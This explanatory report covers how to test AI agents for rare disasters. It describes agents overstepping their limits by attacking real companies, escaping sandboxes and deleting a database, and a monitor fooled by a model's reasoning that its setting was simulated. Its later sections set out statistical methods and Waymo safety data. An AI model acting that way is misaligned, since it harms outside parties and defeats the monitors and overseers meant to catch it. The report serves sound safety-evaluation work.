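When researchers use a replay to test a newer model, the model starts partway through a situation that another model's actions created. Anthropic therefore also built new simulations and ran the models from the beginning. One scenario was a hacking task with no solution inside its stated scope. Another set of scenarios covered ordinary software work that a model couldn't finish without crossing its sandbox boundary.

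| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Tried to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasizes, but in the hacking task both did slightly worse than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These figures are better explained by Mythos 5 being unusually bad than by each generation improving. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time. Even a low score is not reassuring, since Opus 4.7 scored 22% and attacked a real company in four separate runs.

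Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt that the rates predict real behaviour. The AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often a real job combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Most importantly, in every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning correctly described the setting, or at least the people in it, as fake. The messages from the supposed humans may have revealed this, because a language model wrote them.

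A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model treats its surroundings as fake, *f* the rate of harm in those runs, and *r* the rate in all other runs. Then

overall rate of harm = *q* · *f* + (1 − *q*) · *r*

In Anthropic's simulation, *r* was zero. If a model's *q* and *f* were both 0.9, its rate of harm in the test would be 81%, close to Mythos 5's. If the same model mistook a real job for a simulation only 5% of the time, its rate of harm there would be 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the test would have overstated the danger by a factor of 18.

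But the 5% is invented, and the real incidents suggest it could be far too low. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated throughout most of a run on the real internet. One possible cause is that many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. The calculation also assumes that the model's stated belief drives its behaviour. In the replays, the model's statements changed a great deal but its actions hardly did, so the stated belief may be partly an excuse.

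*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's own rerun of the July test in simulation, supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that it is in a simulation. This is good advice, because a tester who discarded every such run would have missed all the severe harm in Anthropic's simulation and might have declared Mythos 5 safe.

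The opposite error, trusting good behaviour in a test, is harder to correct. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Hiding the test may not be feasible. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures. Newer models also don't always behave better in simulations; in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

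### Did the set-up or the model cause the harm?

One reading is that the attacks resulted from the tests' permissive design. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off, which treats the institute as the attacker and the model as its tool. Much of the evidence supports this reading. The testers told models to hack, removed the filters, left internet access open and, in Anthropic's case, said it was closed. AISI also concedes that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

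The other reading is that the models chose routes that nobody had authorized. In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the think tank CNAS takes this view of a related incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. CNAS argues that OpenAI's models acted against their operators' intent when they escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Comparing models in the same test helps separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. All seven models had internet access and no cyber filters. If the set-up alone had caused the behaviour, the rates should have been more similar. However, less capable models may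 not have been able to carry out such actions, and prompts varied between runs. In some runs, Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went beyond the task.

Evidence from training also suggests that the model itself contributed to the harm. Anthropic omitted some exercises that teach models to accept legitimate obstacles from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The set-up therefore explains why the harm could reach real people, but not why one model caused so much more of it than the others. A company that deploys such a model can't rely on its own set-up being free of mistakes.

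Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. AISI also planned a review by METR. METR had listed no report on either case among its publications by late November, though the list may be incomplete. METR sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study the July incident there, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

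METR has also reviewed Anthropic's wider claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with the claim, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to block publication, so their review is a weaker check than the investigation now under way.

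### Building a safer test environment

The incidents suggest several rules for testers, most of which also apply to companies that use agents.

The first is to keep the network closed unless someone can justify opening it. AISI used to enable internet access routinely in its cyber tests, but now requires staff to justify it each time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter network controls. Testers should also check that a closed network is actually closed. Anthropic and its partner believed that theirs was, and the earliest known incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

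The prompt should list the systems the agent may access, and the network should enforce that list, because the effect of a written reminder fades within a few turns. AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The same reasoning favours hard limits for trading agents.

Before a test of ability begins, someone should confirm that it has a solution within its scope. Impossible tasks are useful for testing an agent's disposition, since real jobs are sometimes impossible. Anthropic has added a test of this kind to its checks before each release. But the tester should make the task impossible on purpose, run it in a fully sealed simulation, and give the agent a working way to stop.

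Testers should watch runs live and be able to halt them automatically. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's recorded incidents. Anthropic built them after learning of those incidents, so this is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar failure. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation. Reading the explanation can still help, since the same monitor probably caught the internal model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

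Testers should use more than one question to check what the model believes about its surroundings, because Anthropic found that small changes in wording altered the answers. They can learn more by showing separate copies of the model the same evidence out of context, or by replaying a decision with clearer signs that the target is real or off limits. If the model says the target may be real and attacks anyway, its belief that it was in a test does little to excuse the result.

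## How many trials show that a disaster is rare?

Even a realistic test can miss a rare disaster if it is too short. If each of an agent's decisions has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the agent's chance of getting through *N* decisions safely is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

In the earlier example of a busy trading agent, *p* was 1 in 10,000 and *N* was 6,000, which gave a 45% chance of at least one disaster. When *p* is small, the chance of no disaster is close to e^(−*pN*), where *pN* is the average number of disasters. If *p* falls to a tenth but the agent makes ten times as many decisions, it is therefore about as likely to cause a disaster as before.

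Testers, however, don't know *p* and have to infer it from a record that often contains no disasters.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes *n* decisions in a test and none goes wrong. A clean record would be surprising if *p* were large, so the record puts a limit on *p*. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

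*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After 500 clean decisions, *p* could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 times the rate in the example above. Showing that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so showing the same thing takes about 4.7 million trials with no other failures.

A disaster rate of one in a million decisions may still be too high. The agents in DX Terminal Pro called the model 7.5 million times, so that rate would lead to 7.5 disasters on average, with about a one in 1,800 chance of none. For a 95% chance of none, the expected number of disasters, *pN*, has to be below about 0.05. Showing that requires about 58 disaster-free trials for every decision the agent will make in use. For DX Terminal Pro, which lasted three weeks, that would be almost 440 million trials.

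### Why real trials count for less

These formulas assume that each decision has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. Copies of one model share faults, so their failures are not independent.

DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 agents ran for 21 days, or about 73,600 agent-days. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous day, at least one agent would fail on 30% of days, but large numbers would almost never fail together. If instead one day in 10,000 brought a situation that every copy of the model gets wrong, the average number of failures would be the same, but all 3,505 agents would fail on the same day. The run provides only 21 trials of this kind of shared failure, one for each day. Even if all 21 days passed without a shared failure, the daily chance of one could be as high as 13%.

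Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three driverless taxis entered the same construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. The cars belonged to Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. The three failures were not independent, because the cars met the same closure and probably had the same weakness.

Earlier trials can also affect later ones. In the AI Security Institute's July test, agents reused accounts that another agent had left behind. Conditions change too, so a trading agent's clean record from a calm year may be of little help in predicting how it will behave in a crash. An update to the model can also make the old record irrelevant.

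An opponent poses a more basic problem because *p* is an average over the cases the agent happens to meet. No number of random trials can rule out a rare input that an opponent could find and repeat, as the adversaries did in Go.

**An interval for Mythos 5.** In the July test, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, or 21%. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to keep every value of *p* for which the observed share is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

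|9/43 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 43)

This gives a wide range, from about 11% to 35%, but the calculation assumes that the runs were independent and alike. They may not have been independent, because AISI says that the 19 actions it recorded were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. If, for example, three of the nine runs went out of bounds only because they found something an earlier run had left, the fairer count would be six out of 40, with a range from 7% to 29%. The runs also differed, since they used two cyber ranges and some had faulty prompts. At best, the interval predicts what would happen if AISI repeated the same mixture of runs, not how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in a company.

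### Making failures more common on purpose

Plain sampling doesn't work for very rare events. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, if each trial fails with probability *p*, a sample much smaller than 1 ÷ *p* almost always contains no failures, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Several methods can do better, but each needs an extra assumption.

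Importance sampling tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. In an invented example, an agent pays invoices, and one in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that it gets wrong 10% of the time. It handles all the others correctly, so *p* is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 invoices would probably show no failures. The testers instead choose 500 unusual invoices and 500 ordinary ones, and see about 50 failures. Unusual invoices are 500 times as common in the test as in real life, so each failure counts as only 1/500:

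50 × (1/500) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

The estimate is correct, and it is based on 50 failures instead of none. But the testers had to know how common unusual invoices are and which kind was dangerous. If the agent also got one ordinary invoice in 10,000 wrong, the true failure rate would be twice as high, but the agent would still handle all 500 ordinary invoices correctly in 95% of tests. In the other 5%, a single failure on an ordinary invoice would count almost double and raise the estimate about twentyfold. The method is therefore unreliable when failures come from cases that the testers thought were safe.

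Testers can sample from an altered language model that produces the harmful output more often, then weight the outputs to correct for the change. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mathematics. Each output's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and testers can calculate both from the probabilities the models assign to each token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones for most of the harmful requests tested. This reduction is useful, but 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm an estimate far below 1 in 10,000.

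*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is partly motivated by agents. It notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. However, it estimates the chance of a failure among a model's possible continuations of one fixed prompt. Failure rates are harder to estimate for long agent runs because the weight is a product over every token the model writes. If the altered model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the original model does, the weight falls to about 1/21,000. Weights then vary so much that a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

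### Splitting a failure into stages

Many disasters happen in steps. At PocketOS, the agent found an access token, used it outside its task and then deleted the database. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

Testers can estimate each factor separately. They run the agent 1,000 times and save the state of the roughly ten runs in which it finds a token. They then start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, save the roughly ten in which it uses the token, and do the same for the deletion. About 3,000 runs replace the millions that a direct test would need. With only ten or so successes per stage, chance alone will typically make the final estimate wrong by more than half, but the estimate is still far more informative than a million direct runs with one failure or none.

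The testers have to know the stages in advance, and they will miss an agent that reaches the disaster by another route. The later stages also depend on the few states saved from the earlier ones. Resampling, as Anthropic used it on Mythos 5, resembles the last stage of this method. It can estimate how likely the agent is to continue from a given point, but not how likely the agent was to reach that point.

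*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. The method uses signals from inside the model to find unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts sampling effort to them. It improved estimates on safety-related tasks without altering the model, but it needs a signal that can identify a dangerous beginning. For an agent, testers would also have to save and copy the environment at each stage, which they can do with a simulated network but not with a real market.

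### Searching for failures

In adaptive stress testing, a program controls conditions in the agent's environment, such as sensor errors, delays and the movements of other vehicles, and learns to make the agent fail. It receives a reward when the agent fails and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses, equal to the negative logarithm of that event's probability. A failure that needs three 1-in-100 events has a probability of one in a million, while one that needs a single 1-in-10,000 event is 100 times more likely and has a smaller penalty. The program therefore looks for the most likely way for the agent to fail. Engineers have used the method to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

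The method assumes that the simulator is accurate and that someone knows how likely each disturbance is. It finds one likely route to failure, but hundreds of less likely routes might add up to a greater risk.

Some recent tools for language models also use earlier results to choose each test. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does this for single answers and groups the failures by their causes, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) looks for groups of failures in agents that edit code, browse websites and work in terminals. Both aim to find varied failures instead of the most likely one. This helps developers fix an agent but doesn't produce a failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that finding a failure isn't the same as estimating its probability.

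A DeepMind experiment shows how much harder the second task is. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. They first trained a predictor, *f*(*x*), to estimate the chance of failure from a starting condition *x*, such as the shape of the track. The finished agents failed too rarely to give enough examples, so the predictor learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often.

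To find a failure, the software draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions at random, keeps each with probability √*f*(*x*), the square root of its predicted risk, and runs the agent on those it keeps. It then uses importance sampling to correct for this selection. It weights each failure by 1 ÷ √*f*(*x*), averages over all runs, and multiplies the result by the mean of √*f* over randomly drawn conditions. If the predictor is exact, the square root gives the least noisy estimate. The table shows the number of runs needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

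| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate, standing | 510,000 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as good enough if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. On the standing task, guided testing needed about 450 times as many runs to estimate that rate as to find one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing.

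Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one of the standing agents, this found no failures, even though the agent could still fail. It had apparently learned to handle those cases but still had the general weakness. Developers who test a new agent only on past incidents could miss remaining weaknesses in the same way.

The main assumption is that weaker versions fail in related ways. This was true for the simulated bodies and cars, but it may not be for language models. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in the July test far more often than the other models, so a predictor trained on those models would have had few examples to learn from. The method also assumes a fixed distribution of starting conditions, which an opponent can change.

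### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt that usually produces a safe answer may produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not happened yet. They measure each test prompt's probability of eliciting the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest to a larger number of prompts.

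The trend is a straight line after a change of scale. Each probability *p* becomes a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which the method plots against the logarithm of the number of prompts. An invented example shows what this means:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves with each row. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But if the trend in the first two rows holds, 100,000 prompts will include one that works a tenth of the time.

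Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across all the sample sizes in that experiment, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

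They also gave a model 100,000 different descriptions of its job and asked whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest predicted probability was 0.05. But it was 0.14 on questions where no description in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, and forecasts are most useful in those cases. The questions were multiple choice, so even an accurate forecast doesn't show what an agent with real tools would do.

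The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. The largest predictions covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. A forecast for billions of prompts would depend on the line staying straight far beyond the range the researchers checked.

### What driving has shown

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any autonomous system whose mistakes can kill people. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, calculated how many miles a convincing test would take. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. In 2016, Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles.

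Those miles would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before they released the cars. The first test would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries, because they are more common than deaths.

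By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure means about three crashes instead of 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a fleet that averaged more than nine such crashes over this distance would be unlikely to have had so few.

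The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles that RAND's estimate requires even with no deaths.

Waymo's own researchers made these comparisons, but an independent study found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, but the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

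The construction closure shows that a good average can reveal little about a particular situation. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and according to the state, the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections. Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents. The human benchmark in Waymo's safety figures excludes freeways, so the figures couldn't have shown whether the cars were safe there. A researcher at MIT told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so today's cars differ slightly from those that drove most of the miles in the figures.

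Agents in markets or networks are harder to assess than self-driving cars because fraudsters and intruders try to make them fail, while other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash. Driving also produces many minor crashes that provide evidence before a serious one happens, but a trading agent may have no small failures that resemble its worst one.

### Releasing an agent in stages

If testing can't prove safety before release, the release can provide evidence, as long as early mistakes do little damage. Waymo does this in new cities. A specialist first rides in the car, then the car drives without one but carries only employees, and finally the public can book rides. When Waymo introduced a new car model in 2026, it went back to having a specialist on board.

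For an AI agent, the equivalent of the first stage is to run it alongside people. The agent proposes each action, a person decides what to do, and the developers count the proposals that would have done serious harm. The agent's mistakes cause no losses in this setup, but it can't show how a market or an intruder would react to the agent's actions.

The next stage is to let the agent act with small stakes, and the rule of three can help set their size. After *n* clean decisions, the upper bound on *p* is 3 ÷ *n*. Over the next *n* decisions, an agent at that bound would fail three times on average. If a hard limit caps each loss at *L*, the average total loss is at most

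*n* × (3 ÷ *n*) × *L* = 3*L*

So after 10,000 clean decisions alongside people, a company that could accept an average loss of $300 might let the agent make 10,000 decisions with the loss from each capped at $100. If those are also clean, the record has doubled, and the company can either let the agent make another 20,000 decisions at the same average loss or raise the cap.

This calculation again assumes independent failures. If a shared fault caused all 10,000 decisions to fail, the loss would be $1 million instead of $300. The company therefore also needs a limit on total losses that applies however the failures are related. It should restart the count, at least partly, when the model, the tools or the type of task changes.

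The confidence that a clean stage justifies also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes RAND's calculation for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. Suppose an agent either never fails or fails on average once in 10,000 decisions. After 10,000 clean decisions, engineers who were 90% sure at the start that it never fails should still see a 4% chance that it can fail. Engineers who were 50% sure should see a 27% chance. Careful design and testing before release therefore justify more confidence after each clean stage.

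Opponents can undermine the procedure by waiting. A thief who discovers how to deceive a payment agent has little reason to reveal the method by stealing $100 if the cap will soon be $100,000, so the early stages would show no sign of the attack. Developers can partly compensate by paying outside testers to attack the agent at each stage, with rewards that match the stakes of the next stage.

Some decisions also have no small-stakes version. A government can't limit the consequences of a nuclear strike the way a company can limit a payment to $100. A model that advises on nuclear strikes can run alongside people for years, and its record will still consist almost entirely of exercises and false alarms.
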